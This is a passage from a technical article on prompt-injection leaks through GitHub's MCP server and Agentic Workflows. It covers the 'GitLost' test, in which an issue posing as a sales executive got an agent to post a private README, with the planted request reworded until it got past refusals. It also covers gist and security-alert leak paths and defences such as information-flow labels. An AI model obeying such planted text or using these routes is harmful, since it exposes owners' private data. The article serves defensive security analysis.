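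A leak can also stay within the rule if the attacker uses parts of GitHub other than repositories, such as gists. Suppose the user has enabled the gist tools and asks the agent to adapt a stranger's gist for a private project. The agent follows instructions planted in the gist to open a private file and publish its contents as a new public gist. Only one of these calls names a repository, so there is no second repository for the rule to compare it with.

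Even a public repository can contain private data. The server's security tools, which are not in the default set, can read alerts about unfixed weaknesses or passwords committed by mistake. GitHub shows these alerts only to people with the right permissions, but an agent that can read them could describe one in a public comment on the same repository.

The rule blocks a lot of harmless work. It stops an outsider's agent from opening a pull request from a fork to the original project, because the two repositories have different owners, even though both are public. It also stops an agent from reading a public library's documentation while fixing private code that uses the library.

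The rule is blunt because it blocks every case in which the agent reads from one repository and writes to another. If a developer has p private and q public repositories, there are (p + q)(p + q − 1) such combinations, but only pq of them move text from a private repository to a public one. With eight private and two public repositories, the rule blocks 90 combinations to prevent 16 dangerous ones. Some of the other 74 might still show private text to the wrong colleagues, but none would publish it to strangers.

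A more precise rule would block only the step from private data to a public page. To apply it, the monitor has to know which repositories are public, and the owner and name in a tool call don't show this. A monitor running on the developer's computer would have to look it up on GitHub.

### Which control to choose

A developer who uses an agent only on public code should start with a token that covers no private repositories. GitHub enforces that limit on every request made with the token, whatever the model does, and the developer gives up little. If the work needs private code, read-only mode is the better choice, as long as the session has no other way to send data out. Lockdown mode suits maintainers who want help with their own team's posts, but its documented coverage has gaps, so it is a poor choice as the only defence.

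None of these controls suits a maintainer who wants an agent to read strangers' bug reports, consult private code and answer in public, because that job requires all three roles.

| Control | Role removed | Remaining path | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token without private repositories | Private-data holder | Private data from other tools; damage to public repositories | No help with private code; fine-grained tokens exclude some kinds of work |
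| Separate instances in separate sessions | Private-data holder in one, sink in the other | Both instances in one session; text carried over by the user | No single session for tasks that need both |
| Lockdown mode | Source, in part | Operations missing from the documented list; text posted by trusted authors or bots; private repositories | No sorting or answering of outsiders' issues |
| Cleaning of incoming text | None | Visible instructions | Almost none |
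| Read-only mode | Sink | Other tools that can send data; the user's own pasting | The agent cannot post, edit or merge |
| Hand-picked tools | Depends on the selection | Any remaining tool that accepts free text | Some effort; tools that combine several operations |
| Secret scanning | None | Private data that does not look like a credential; possibly disguised credentials | Occasional blocked calls |
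| One repository per session | None, but separates the roles | Searches, gists, security alerts and other connectors | No forks, and no work across repositories |

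## The July 2026 leak from GitHub's own agent workflows

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered technical preview in February 2026, the agent reads from GitHub but does not write to it directly. The agent proposes changes, and a separate step carries out the kinds that the workflow's author has allowed. Separating reading from writing did not prevent a leak in a test that Sasi Levi described in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. Levi leads research at Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents.

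### How an agentic workflow runs

GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. Developers normally write these jobs in a configuration language, but with Agentic Workflows they write a Markdown file, which is plain text with light formatting. The file's header sets the event that starts the run, the permissions, the AI model and which writes are allowed. The developer writes the agent's instructions below the header in ordinary English. A compiler then turns the file into a standard Actions job.

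Nobody watches the run or approves its steps, so GitHub's engineers planned for an agent that misbehaves. In GitHub's post *Under the hood*, they assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will "abuse legitimate channels". The post and GitHub's *Security Architecture* together describe a run roughly as follows.

1. The system cleans the text of the issue or comment that triggered the run. It disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags, removes links to untrusted sites and shortens very long posts.
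2. The agent starts in an isolated container. A firewall lets it contact only a list of approved internet domains.
3. To read from GitHub, the agent calls the GitHub MCP server through a gateway. The server runs in read-only mode, and the gateway keeps the access token out of the agent's reach.
4. To write, the agent sends a request to a second MCP server, called safe outputs, which stores the request without carrying it out.
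5. After the agent has finished, another AI agent looks through the stored requests for leaked credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow stops before writing anything.
6. A separate job with permission to write carries out the remaining requests. Fixed checks limit the kind and number of writes and remove unwanted content, such as links and access tokens.

GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify a repository. Nothing in Noma's test contradicts that.

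### A sales executive's questions

Noma ran the test on its own account, which had a public repository named `poc` and a private one named `testlocal`. The workflow in `poc` started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. It read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the account's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a follow-up from a sales executive who had just met a customer. *GitLost*, an analysis by MCP Directory, a website that lists MCP servers, reproduces the issue. The supposed executive asked about the colour of a login page, then for the contents of the READMEs in `poc` and `testlocal`. The agent fetched both files and answered all the questions in one public comment.

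The private README contained a title and the words "Developer test local". That text had no value, but the agent could have copied a more valuable file in the same way.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent refused the planted request when the researchers made it on its own. They tried variations until a reworded request got past the guardrails. Levi published the issue and the record of the successful run, but not how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

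An outsider can open an issue on a public project but cannot assign it. Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, which is true only if someone or something else starts the workflow. Levi says an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. A project that runs its agent on every new issue would therefore be easier to attack than one where a maintainer assigns issues by hand.

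GitHub's system is designed to check roles and permissions before a run begins, but Levi does not explain how the check applied here. If the check applies to whoever assigned the issue, a maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue passes, and the agent then reads the stranger's text.

Compared with the `pacman` leak of May 2025, this attack involved a newer model, a read-only server and a much shorter list of permitted writes. There was also no user present who could have refused a suspicious call. In both cases, a stranger wrote the issue, the token covered private repositories, and the agent's words would appear on a public page.

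### Why the separate writing step let the file through

The workflow's author had allowed the agent to post a comment on a public issue, and that comment was the sink. The workflow stored the comment until the agent had finished and gave the write permission to another job, so the same text was published a few moments later by a different program.

The fixed checks were unlikely to block the comment. Comments were a permitted kind of write, and the agent made only one. Its text included no access token, and the private README had no link to remove. To detect the leak, the writing step would have had to check whether text from a private repository was going to a public issue. The documented checks on type, number and content do not make that comparison.

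The AI agent in step 5 could in principle have noticed. It examines the stored requests and the context of the original run but cannot see the live repositories, so it may not be able to tell whether `testlocal` is private. By default, it also uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so a request worded well enough to seem routine to the first agent may also seem routine to the second.

GitHub had foreseen that credentials could leak this way. *Under the hood* warns that an agent under an attacker's control could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub responded by keeping credentials away from the agent. That works for access tokens, which the agent doesn't need to see, but it cannot work for private files that the agent is supposed to read.

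Separating the two steps still prevents a good deal of harm. An agent limited to one comment cannot merge malicious code, delete files or flood a project with hundreds of pull requests, whatever a stranger tells it. It also cannot create a new public repository, as the agents in Glow's investigation did. The system can enforce these limits by checking the kind and number of writes, without understanding the text.

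The more freely the agent can choose what the writing step publishes, the more private data can escape. If a workflow can only put one of eight labels on an issue, each run has eight possible results and can reveal at most three bits of private information (2³ = 8). An attacker would need many runs to obtain even a short password, whereas a comment can hold a whole file. For a maintainer who only wants help sorting bug reports, a workflow limited to labels is far safer than one that also writes replies.

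MCP Directory points out that the data passed through two MCP servers, GitHub's own and safe outputs. A tool graph analysis that follows data only between servers could therefore have found this flow if it counted safe outputs as a sink. A reviewer who looked only at the GitHub server would have seen that read-only mode was on and might have concluded that the agent couldn't publish anything.

### Which protections were on

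Levi says that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak but does not say which ones were active. MCP Directory copied the workflow's header and part of its compiled configuration from Noma's public repository. The table lists those settings and what they imply about the leak.

| Protection | In the published settings | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only GitHub server | On | Prevented direct writes but allowed the private file to be read |
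| Safe outputs | On, with a comment as the only permitted write | Posted the comment |
| Gateway's limit on repositories | Present, with its value set during the run | Did not exclude `testlocal` |
| Gateway's filter on authors | Present, with its value set during the run | Unknown |
| Firewall | Not shown | None, because the data left through GitHub itself |
| AI threat detection | Not shown | If it ran, it let the comment through |
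| Cleaning of the issue's text | Not shown | Little, because the request was in plain English |

It is also unclear which guardrail the rewording defeated. MCP Directory names the threat-detection job. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot's guardrails, although the workflow's header selects Claude Opus 4.6. Levi writes that the new wording made the model reframe its output instead of refusing. This sounds like the main agent's own trained tendency to refuse, which is separate from the layers GitHub built around it.

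The published accounts do not establish how the issue's text reached the agent either. There are two possible routes, and only one passes through the gateway.

If the agent fetched the issue with a GitHub tool, the gateway could have withheld it, because its filter can hide posts by insufficiently trusted authors. GitHub applies such a filter automatically in public repositories, according to documentation from May 2026. The test used version 0.32.0 of the GitHub server, which is older than the June 2026 version described earlier, so the filter may have worked differently at the time.

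In the other, more direct route, the system gives the workflow the cleaned text of the triggering issue, and whoever writes the workflow can insert that text into the agent's prompt. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the author filter as covering the GitHub MCP server and GitHub's command-line program. Text already in the prompt would pass through neither, so the filter would probably never examine it.

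Levi says only that the workflow read the title and body. MCP Directory writes that the agent read the body "as its task instructions", which suggests the direct route. But MCP Directory reproduces only the header, not the English instructions below it that would show whether that route was used.

Even if the text did come through the gateway, the test would not prove that the filter had failed, because the researchers controlled the repository. If they opened the issue from the owner's account, the filter would have correctly treated its author as trusted. A convincing test would need an issue from an unrelated account and a record of the trust level in force. Until someone publishes one, GitLost is very weak evidence about the filter, though it is good evidence about the writing step.

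### A flaw in the product or a misconfigured workflow?

Several programmers replied on Noma's issue that the researchers had caused the leak themselves. The workflow's header listed read permission only for its own repository. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can read that repository and public ones by default, but needs an extra credential for any other private repository. Somebody therefore had to create a token that covered `testlocal` and give it to the workflow. One critic quoted GitHub's advice to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Another, on Hacker News, compared the set-up to running strangers' code in a job that holds secrets, which developers have long known to avoid.

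This objection is correct about the default settings. A team that installs Agentic Workflows without adding a token is not exposed to the leak Noma demonstrated, though much of the coverage suggested it was. Noma's "critical" label also deserves some caution, as Invariant's did.

MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that what matters is how many organizations have created the same conditions without noticing the danger. It guesses that at least one has, but nobody seems to have counted.

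The mistake seems easy to make, partly because GitHub promotes the product for work across repositories. Its launch post quotes an executive at the car retailer Carvana who praises "changes that span multiple repositories". The extra token can also be hard to spot. If a developer saves it as a secret named `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, the workflow uses it without any mention in the Markdown file. A colleague who reviews the header would see narrow permissions and nothing about the broader token. Unless the workflow's author sets a limit, the agent can then read every repository that the token covers.

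Levi's explanation falls between the two readings. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, he describes a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its input, which came from a public one. The administrator creates that mismatch by adding the token. But GitHub supplied the step that published the reply, and designed it on the assumption that an attacker might control the agent.

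The token let the agent read `testlocal`, but that does not explain why a system built to vet an untrusted agent's writes would publish a private file. A narrower token would have prevented this leak, as it would have in May 2025, but a team whose workflow needs the broader access can only avoid public replies or have a person approve them. The fairest description of GitLost is a dangerous configuration that GitHub's product allowed and could have blocked.

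### GitHub's response

Noma informed GitHub before publishing, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub knew about the disclosure. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing credentials between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when the first reports appeared. MCP Directory found no CVE entry for the vulnerability.

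Kiteworks, which sells data security products, says in a later newsletter, *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, that GitHub updated the documentation after the disclosure. The claim is hard to verify because the newsletter does not identify the page or the change.

GitHub seems to have made no public statement about GitLost, but it did change the product. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request merged on 12 July, lets a workflow's author opt out of a restriction on moving private data to public places, so the restriction presumably applies by default. The option is missing from the table of gateway settings in version 1.14.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, from May, but according to the pull request, version 1.15.0 already defines it. The pull request also added a passage on private-to-public flows to the documentation, which may be the update that Kiteworks meant.

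The merge came six days after Noma's disclosure, but the description of the change does not mention GitLost. *Under the hood* announces similar GitHub controls that would take into account whether a repository is public or private. That plan almost certainly predates the disclosure, because the post still presents lockdown mode as the current filter, and GitHub replaced that setting in Agentic Workflows in March. Noma may have sped up the work, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

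The Next Web reported that GitLost has no code fix. That is fair to say of prompt injection, but the leak also required publishing the private file, and ordinary code can block that step.

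## Labelling data inside the connector

To stop an agent from publishing a private file, a program must check where the agent's text came from and who can read the page it would appear on. Role labels on connectors and tools don't include either fact. Information-flow control instead labels each item the connector returns and each place it can write to, and compares the labels at every read and write. GitHub has built a version of this into Agentic Workflows.

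### Two labels and two rules

GitHub's version follows decentralized information-flow control, a well-studied model. As GitHub Next describes it, every item of data and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags.

A secrecy label records where data came from. A file in the private repository `acme/private` would carry the tag `repo:acme/private`. A file in the public repository `acme/site` needs no tag, so its secrecy label is the empty set, ∅. The agent's secrecy label lists the private places whose data it may hold.

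An integrity label records how much the project trusts an item's author or reviewers. The agent can read only items whose integrity label is at least as high as its own.

In the table, S is a secrecy label, I is an integrity label, a is the agent and x is the item or place. The sign ⊆ means every tag in the left set is also in the right set.

| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
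| The agent reads x | S(x) ⊆ S(a) | I(a) ⊆ I(x) |
| The agent writes to x | S(a) ⊆ S(x) | I(x) ⊆ I(a) |

Each action has to meet both a secrecy condition and an integrity condition. The secrecy conditions keep private text away from people who aren't allowed to see it. The integrity conditions keep untrusted text away from the agent and stop an agent that accepts strangers' comments from changing something people trust more, such as the project's main code.

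An agent with the secrecy label {repo:acme/private} may read the private file, because the file's only tag is in the agent's set. It may not comment on `acme/site`, because {repo:acme/private} is not contained in ∅. An agent with an empty secrecy label may comment there, since ∅ ⊆ ∅, but it may not read the private file. Neither agent can therefore move private text to the public page.

The comparison ignores the wording of the comment, so an attacker gets the same refusal after having the agent paraphrase a salary, translate it or put spaces between the digits. Rehearsing the attack until the model always obeys doesn't change the result either. A secret scanner can't guarantee this because it has to recognize the data.

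The choice of tags determines how much ordinary work the rules block. In the earlier example, a developer has eight private and two public repositories, and Invariant's one-repository rule blocks all 90 ways of reading from one repository and writing to another. If every private repository has its own tag, the secrecy rules block 72 of them, 16 from private to public (8 × 2) and 56 from one private repository to another (8 × 7). If all eight share a single tag, the rules block only the 16. The shared tag is more convenient, but it would let text from one customer's private repository reach another customer's.

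### A label that grows as the agent reads

With a fixed label, the developer must decide before the session whether the agent may read private data or publish. In another version of the model, the agent starts with an empty secrecy label and adds the tags of everything it reads, so after reading x its label becomes S(a) ∪ S(x). The write rule stays the same.

| Step | Agent's secrecy label beforehand | Result |
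|---|---|---|
| Read an issue on `acme/site` | ∅ | Allowed; the label stays empty |
| Comment on that issue | ∅ | Allowed |
| Read a file in `acme/private` | ∅ | Allowed; the label becomes {repo:acme/private} |
| Comment on the public issue again | {repo:acme/private} | Blocked |
| Comment on an issue in `acme/private` | {repo:acme/private} | Allowed |

The two comments on the public issue could be identical. The agent may post the earlier one because it has seen nothing private yet.

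Integrity changes in the other direction. After an agent reads a stranger's post, it keeps only the integrity tags that the post also has, so it can no longer write to more trusted places.

The paired `pacman` sessions look identical in a tool graph, but the agent's secrecy label, which can gain tags with each read, differs between them. In the harmless session, the agent reads a file from another public repository, so the label stays empty and the agent can open the pull request. In the leak, reading the private file adds a tag to the label, so the write rule blocks the pull request.

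GitHub's gateway, the program between the agent and its MCP servers, seems to support both versions. According to *Environment Variables*, a reference page for the gateway's settings, the default strict mode denies violations, filter mode removes what the rules deny, and propagate mode adjusts the agent's labels automatically.

### A guard that understands GitHub and a monitor that doesn't

Deciding which tags an item gets requires knowledge of GitHub. GitHub Next divides the work between two programs, and each tool call goes through four stages.

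1. The agent calls a tool through the gateway.
2. A program called the guard examines the call's arguments and the information GitHub returns about each item, such as its author and repository. It translates these into tags.
3. A program called the reference monitor compares those tags with the agent's. It treats them as meaningless strings and applies the same subset tests to all of them.
4. The gateway lets the call through, refuses it, or removes the items that failed and passes on the rest.

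This design can handle searches, which Invariant's rule may miss, because the guard labels results as well as arguments. Each repository that `search_repositories` returns can have its own tag, so the gateway could withhold the name Jupiter Star and still return the public results.

The split also makes it easier to add services. To cover Jira, developers would write a guard that handles tickets and projects, and they would not need to change the monitor. Each additional connector still needs a guard written by someone who knows the service well.

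The number of connectors or tools an agent has doesn't matter here, because the monitor compares an item with a destination. It checks a flow inside GitHub's server the same way as a flow from GitHub to Slack. But this works only if the data passes through the gateway, and a query sent through Supabase's `execute_sql` can move data within the database without doing so. The monitor would have to work out from the query's text what the query reads and where it writes, which is much harder than checking whether a repository is private.

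### Trust levels and defaults

In practice, GitHub uses these labels for integrity filtering, which hides items from the agent if they fall below a minimum level of trust. GitHub defines five levels on its reference page.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Posts by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches within a public repository; everything in private repositories; posts by trusted bots and users |
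| `unapproved` | Posts by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including posts by people with no connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Posts by accounts on the workflow's block list, which the agent never receives |

The levels are cumulative, so a minimum of `approved` also admits merged items. Sets can express this order if each level keeps the tags of the levels below it. An approved issue might carry {unapproved, approved}, and a contributor's issue only {unapproved}. An agent whose minimum is {unapproved, approved} can read the approved issue but not the contributor's.

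On 17 March 2026, GitHub replaced lockdown mode in Agentic Workflows and set the default minimum integrity level to `approved` for public repositories and `none` for private and internal ones (GitHub lists this as a breaking change). Four days later, according to GitHub, it closed a gap that had exempted public repositories from the minimum when a workflow authenticated as a GitHub App, a kind of automated account. GitHub named integrity filtering among the safeguards when Agentic Workflows entered public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

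Maintainers can also change the level of a single item. A label they choose, such as "human-reviewed", raises an issue to `approved`, and a refusal label lowers it to `none`. Since version 0.68.2, maintainers can do the same with emoji reactions if the workflow's author enables the feature. Refusal overrides approval, and nothing overrides a block. The gateway logs each item it removes, along with the tool, the author and the reason, so a maintainer can start with a strict minimum and relax it if the agent is missing too much.

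This is more flexible than lockdown mode, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public still needs a lower minimum integrity level than the default. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for that job and `none` for spam detection, where it advises people to review the agent's output before applying it. At `unapproved`, an attacker could probably qualify as a contributor by getting one spelling correction merged. Workflows that answer strangers have the weakest integrity protection, so they rely on secrecy labels to prevent leaks.

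### GitHub tracked secrecy before it enforced it

In the post that explains the model, GitHub Next acknowledged that Agentic Workflows did not yet use its secrecy labels to block anything. The system labelled and tracked data from private repositories, but integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The post is undated, but it describes emoji reactions, which arrived in version 0.68.2. GitHub released version 0.68.1 on 10 April 2026, so the statement almost certainly dates from mid-April or later.

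By 28 April, the gateway could check secrecy when an agent wrote something. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the introduction to version 0.3.1 of the gateway, describes a "write-sink" policy that lists the secrecy tags an output server will accept, and explains how to fill in the list. In Agentic Workflows, that server is safe outputs.

| Repositories the agent may read | Tags the output server accepts |
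|---|---|
| All, or all public ones | Any |
| `owner/repo` | `private:owner/repo` |
| Everything under `owner` | `private:owner` |

These lists could not have stopped a leak like GitLost. If the agent may read everything, which was the documented default, the output server accepts everything. If the agent may read one private repository, the server accepts text from that repository, even when the next step will post it on a public issue. The list depends on what the agent can read, but the write rule has to depend on who can read the destination. A public issue should have an empty secrecy label, but the policy effectively gives it the same tags as the agent.

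GitHub seems to have supplied the missing fact on 12 July, in the pull request that introduced the `private-to-public-flows` setting. The pull request describes two protections (GitHub). One limits a workflow in a public repository to reading public repositories. The other checks the destination's visibility when the agent writes. In terms of the earlier example, the read restriction gives every workflow in a public repository an empty secrecy label, so the agent in Noma's test could not have opened `testlocal`. A workflow in a private repository would still need the check on writes, because it may read private files and post to a public project.

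A workflow's author can turn off both protections for every server by setting `private-to-public-flows` to `allow`, or exempt particular servers from only the check on writes by listing them. In strict mode, which applies stricter compile-time checks, the compiler rejects `allow` but accepts the list.

GitHub's *Releases* lists the setting in version 0.82.9, a pre-release dated 13 July. That version also fixed the default policy for GitHub's command-line program, which had not properly respected repository visibility. After the fix, workflows in public repositories could no longer use the program to reach private ones. GitHub's *MCP Gateway*, a later introduction to the gateway, describes the restriction to public repositories as the default.

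All three accounts come from unofficial mirrors of GitHub's site, so the new default is unconfirmed. GitHub's official page on the tools doesn't mention the setting. It says an agent may read every repository its token covers unless the author sets a limit, but that version of the page may predate the change. To avoid depending on the default, an author can set `allowed-repos` to `current`, which the official page documents. The agent can then read only the repository where the workflow runs.

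### Labelling tools instead of data

Labelling every item takes effort, and some researchers have looked for an easier way to enforce similar rules. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a gateway called SAMOS that uses labels on tools. A developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of what each tool reads, and of what it writes, as high or low. Optional labels record whether the tool needs capabilities such as network or file access. The gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each call.

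The thesis applies SAMOS to the May 2025 attack. Listing the issues on a public repository marks the session as low. The planted issue then leads the agent to request a private file, which is labelled high, so the gateway blocks the request. This stops the attack before any private text enters the context, one call earlier than a growing secrecy label would. SAMOS also blocks a legitimate request to consult private code about a public bug report, even if the agent would never have published anything.

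This scheme fits GitHub's server poorly because `get_file_contents` has no single correct label. If an administrator marks it high, the agent can't open public files after reading a public issue, but marking it low lets the agent open private files too. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the repository's confidentiality with each result, or that the developer could split it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Reporting confidentiality with each result is already labelling data. Splitting the tool keeps the labels fixed, but the server then has to check the repository's visibility on every call to make sure the model has chosen the right tool.

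Ntousakis says that SAMOS blocks the attack while preserving the original functionality. The evidence is a single worked case, without a success rate over repeated attacks, a count of ordinary tasks that still work or a measurement of delay. It supports only the narrower conclusion that a gateway can stop this sequence if it knows which repositories are private.

### What MCP lets a server declare

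A gateway would not need a separate guard for each service if servers described their data in a standard way. The protocol has let servers describe their tools since March 2025, but only through four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change may destroy something | Yes |
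| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

None of these hints concerns secrecy. `openWorldHint` comes closest to covering integrity, because it indicates that a result may contain outsiders' text. But hints are part of the tool's definition and don't change between calls, so `issue_read` has the same hints whether it returns a stranger's post or a confidential one.

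A client also can't rely on hints from an unknown server, which could label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. This is a small obstacle for GitHub's own server, since a user who gives it a token already trusts it with access to their GitHub account.

A proposal called SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", would go further by letting servers label what a tool returns. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while using MCP in their own products. Under the proposal, GitHub's server could label each file it returns as private or public, and any client could apply the write rule without GitHub-specific code.

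SEP-1913 was still a draft in March 2026, one of five open proposals for new annotations or related features. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic was about to consider whether annotations belong on responses. In the meantime, an organization that runs both the client and the server can put its own marks in the `_meta` field, though other companies' clients will ignore them.

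Even a perfect annotation would only supply the label. Something like GitHub's reference monitor would still have to compare the labels and block the call. The protocol's maintainers say that annotations don't enforce anything, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or sandboxing.

### When a label is wrong

The monitor is simple enough to check thoroughly, so most mistakes will be in the guard. If the guard gives an item too many secrecy tags, the agent can't do some useful work, and if it leaves one out, the monitor allows a leak.

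In version 0.2.6 of the gateway, GitHub closed five gaps in the guard's coverage of the GitHub server, including in how it classified writes and labelled data (GitHub). The same version made the guard use a repository's visibility when labelling build logs. These logs can contain private code and file names, but they are easy to overlook because they don't look like documents.

The guard also has to keep up with the kinds of request GitHub accepts. A companion program applies the same labels to requests that bypass the MCP server, such as those from the command line. In April 2026 it recognized about 25 address patterns in one of GitHub's two programming interfaces. The later mirrored page lists about 50, plus about 15 query patterns for the other interface. Somebody had to match each additional pattern to a label. When the guard doesn't recognize a request, it is safest to refuse it or assume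 that the result is private.

A guard that checked only a repository's visibility would give a public project's private security alerts an empty secrecy label. Labels can also go out of date. If an owner makes a public repository private during a long session, text the agent has already read would keep its empty label.

Some text may never get a label, such as a triggering issue that the workflow's author inserts directly into the prompt. This doesn't harm secrecy if the issue is public. But the agent's integrity label stays the same after it reads a stranger's words, so the monitor will treat the agent as more trustworthy than it is.

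### When a trusted author is compromised

Integrity labels record who wrote or approved a text. GitHub Next concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments will still count as `approved`.

An attacker may not need the account, because everything in a private repository counts as `approved`, including a customer's email that a company copies there automatically. A merged pull request gets the highest trust level regardless of who wrote it, so an instruction planted in a long documentation change also gets that level if the reviewer overlooks it. Workflow authors can add to the gateway's built-in list of trusted bots but can't remove entries from it (GitHub).

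Approval labels are another weak point. GitHub Next's example treats an issue as approved once it carries the label "triaged". Strangers can't normally add labels to someone else's project, but many maintainers want an agent to add them. If one workflow lets an agent read strangers' issues and label them, a planted instruction could make it apply "triaged", and a second workflow with a higher minimum would then accept the issue. The reference page describes a check on who adds an emoji reaction but not on who adds a label. Maintainers should reserve approval labels for people and leave them out of any list an agent may choose from.

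Secrecy labels don't depend on the author. If an attacker plants instructions through a maintainer's account and the agent obeys them, the private file still has its tag and the public page still has an empty label, so the monitor blocks the agent from copying the file to the page. The attacker could still do other damage, such as having the agent add malicious code to a repository that its labels allow it to change. The risk of a compromised account is a strong reason to enforce both kinds of label.

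### After one private read

Under a growing label, reading one private file stops the agent from publishing anything for the rest of the session. The monitor can't detect whether a comment draws on that file, because the model may have reworded the contents or the file may have influenced a choice, so it must treat the whole context as private. An agent that reads an internal style guide could then be unable to thank a contributor for a bug report.

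An attacker could exploit this by planting an issue that asks the agent to open a private file. The issue would no longer cause a leak, but it could stop the agent from answering anyone else in that session. An agent with a fixed empty label would fail to open the file and carry on, so the fixed label is the better choice for an agent that mainly talks to the public.

Having the agent post its public replies before it opens anything private helps in some cases, and using two sessions helps in others. Ntousakis suggests that an agent in a high-confidentiality session could get public information by starting a separate low-confidentiality session with another agent. This keeps planted text out of the private session only if the answer comes back in a form too limited to carry instructions.

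FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, controls what enters the model's memory. According to Ntousakis, it works in the planner, the part of the agent that decides which tools to call. It can keep a tool's output out of memory, and it checks that results have a fixed structure. SAMOS instead lets the model see everything a permitted call returns. Ntousakis compares the two designs without measuring either.

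For a single GitHub connector, this approach could allow work that a growing label would stop. Suppose a stranger reports a crash and the maintainer wants to know whether the company's private product has the same fault. A separate component could search the private code and return only "yes" or "no", keeping the code out of the main agent's context. The answer is still private information, so someone has to authorize the agent to publish it. Each answer reveals very little, as with a workflow that can only apply labels, but the number of questions still needs a limit.

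None of this helps when the public reply has to include the private content itself, for example when a maintainer wants to quote ten lines of internal code to explain a bug. The rules correctly classify that as a flow from private to public, so the only way to allow it is to make an exception.

### Who may approve an exception

The model is called "decentralized" because whoever owns a piece of data controls its tags and can decide to release it without asking a central administrator, but cannot release anyone else's data.

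The workflow's author controls GitHub's `private-to-public-flows` setting, and may maintain the public project without being responsible for the private repository. The setting can exempt all servers or named servers, but not a single file or repository, so an author who needs to publish one changelog would also remove the check from everything else the token can read. The private repository's owner can still limit the damage by refusing to grant a token that covers that repository.

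A narrower exception would apply to one piece of text and one destination. Model Context Protocol's post on annotations quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggests blocking any action that could send data out of a tainted session, or requiring "explicit human approval" for it. With labels, a client could ask only when text is about to move from private to public, which would also reduce confirmation fatigue. The user would see no prompts in the harmless `pacman` session and one in the leak, where the client could tell the user that the agent had read a private repository and was about to publish on a public one.

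The agent must not be able to answer the prompt itself, and neither should a second model that reads the same context, because the planted text could manipulate both. In an unattended workflow, the safe outputs step could hold the comment until someone responsible for the private repository has read it. This would delay the public reply, perhaps until the next working day, but only when the agent used private material to write it.
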